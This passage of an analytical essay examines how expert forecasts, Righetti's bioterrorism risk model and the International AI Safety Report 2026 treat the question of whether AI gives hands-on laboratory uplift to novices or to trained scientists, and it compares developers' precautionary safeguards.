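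Experts therefore expected a model to pass the test later than one did and, judging by the Active Site trial, overestimated how much passing it would help novices. The later survey took place after o3 had passed, yet its median forecast before the trial results was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. The two surveys asked different people about slightly different events, so this doesn't show that any forecaster was inconsistent. But it is a reason to doubt forecasts of the form "if AI can do this, the risk will rise by that much", since forecasters may not raise their estimates when the condition is met.

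### Where hands-on skill enters a risk estimate

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, had earlier tried to separate skill from the other factors in the risk. His *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) models attacks by one person or a very small group with six quantities: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could do the laboratory work, how often the authorities would stop them, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

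Only the second quantity measures laboratory skill, which includes planning and handling as well as perception. Giving every novice a specialist's perceptual skill would not change the other five, except that more people might try if the work looked easier. Perceptual skill could still matter, because the model multiplies the share of capable people by the other factors. If poor perception alone keeps half of the otherwise capable people from succeeding, removing that obstacle would double the risk. Nobody has measured the actual proportion.

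In Righetti's main scenario, AI coaches people in both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. The scenario applies only if a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work. Active Site tested different, partly simplified tasks, but a gain that large on its core tasks would be outside the plausible range for mid-2025 models.

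The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues also treated skill as one factor among several. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk would only about double, from 0.3% to 0.7%, even though success was five times as common with AI. Their estimate also covers laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether a chatbot can teach a novice.

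Panels that advise governments have become more definite about what models can supply. In October 2025, the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* warned that laboratory skills that had historically limited weapons development might spread more widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that AI systems can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. It cites o3, which outperformed 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. However, written questions mainly test knowledge that people can put into words.

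The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says some experts think novices would still face serious obstacles, including obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Perceptual skill could matter only for the procedures. The report describes the evidence on real-world uplift as mixed, but it was published too early to include the Active Site results. Researchers usually test people on similar but harmless tasks because of legal limits and the danger of publishing harmful information. Forecasters therefore have to guess how far the results of even a large, careful trial apply to harmful tasks.

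The same report describes how three AI developers took precautions in 2025 despite that uncertainty. OpenAI treated two systems as having "high" capability as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence that they could help novices cause severe harm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Google DeepMind added safeguards after one of its models set off an early warning. Under this approach, doubt about whether novices have the necessary hands-on skill lowers the estimated risk but does not remove the need for precautions. Writing for METR after the trial, Righetti argued for building safeguards before trials show an urgent need, because safeguards take months to develop.

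The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) used another standard. It rates its model's biological-weapons risk as "limited" because the model adds an immaterial amount to what people can already do with models whose weights anyone can download. The developer considered tests of the model's knowledge, agentic performance and refusal rate, as well as evidence on human uplift. This kind of comparison can show whether releasing one more model increases the danger, but not that the danger is low, because every new model could add little to a baseline that keeps rising. In its discussion of chemistry, the report also concedes that a high multiple-choice score does not demonstrate practical capability.

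### Whether to measure novices or trained people

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make people with expertise more efficient or enable novices. The answer affects whom researchers should recruit for uplift trials, and Active Site recruited novices for its trial.

The main reason to study novices is that there are so many of them. If AI removed the need for training, the number of people able to do harm could grow enormously. Novices are also easier to study, because they all start with little skill and researchers can randomly divide them into similar groups.

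People who want to study trained users reply that AI will probably help such users first, because they know what to ask, can recognise bad advice and already have much of the practical skill. By the time a trial shows that novices can succeed, models may have been giving dangerous help to more experienced people for some time. The historical programmes also employed many trained scientists. One forecaster's timeline, *AI and Biological Risk*, puts significant help for experts before comparable help for novices at each stage, in one case by more than a year.

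In Righetti's model, both sides could be right at different times. The expected number of attempts by each group is the product of his figures for the number of people in it, the share able to do the laboratory work, and the share of those who would try. This calculation does not account for people the authorities would stop.

| Group | Number of people | Able to do the laboratory work, without and with AI coaching | Share of expected attempts, without and with AI coaching |
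|---|---|---|---|
| People with a PhD in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 53%, 9% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 35%, 69% |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 12%, 21% |

Without AI coaching, a tiny group of specialists accounts for about half of the expected attempts, so help for trained people matters a great deal. With coaching, the specialists' share falls to about one in ten. These shares depend heavily on Righetti's guesses about how many people in each group would want to cause an epidemic. He assumes that, without AI, a capable specialist is ten times as likely to try as a capable science graduate, and there are too few past cases to check this.

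Trials with experts would be harder to run. Righetti notes in his article for METR that expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and the work would need stricter oversight. Experts also differ widely in what they can already do. Researchers could partly address this by having each expert do one harmless task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order.

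The two kinds of trial would also provide different evidence about perceptual skill. A biologist who has spent years looking at cultures already knows how to judge them, so any help she gets from AI will mostly be with planning, reading or analysis. Her results could matter greatly for a forecast of misuse but show almost nothing about whether a model can teach perceptual skill. A trial with novices could show that if it included a test without the model, but so far forecasters have had only trials in which participants could use the model throughout. For example, Zhang and colleagues found large gains on computer-based problems, but a novice who lost access to the model would lose those gains too, unless she had learned something while using it.
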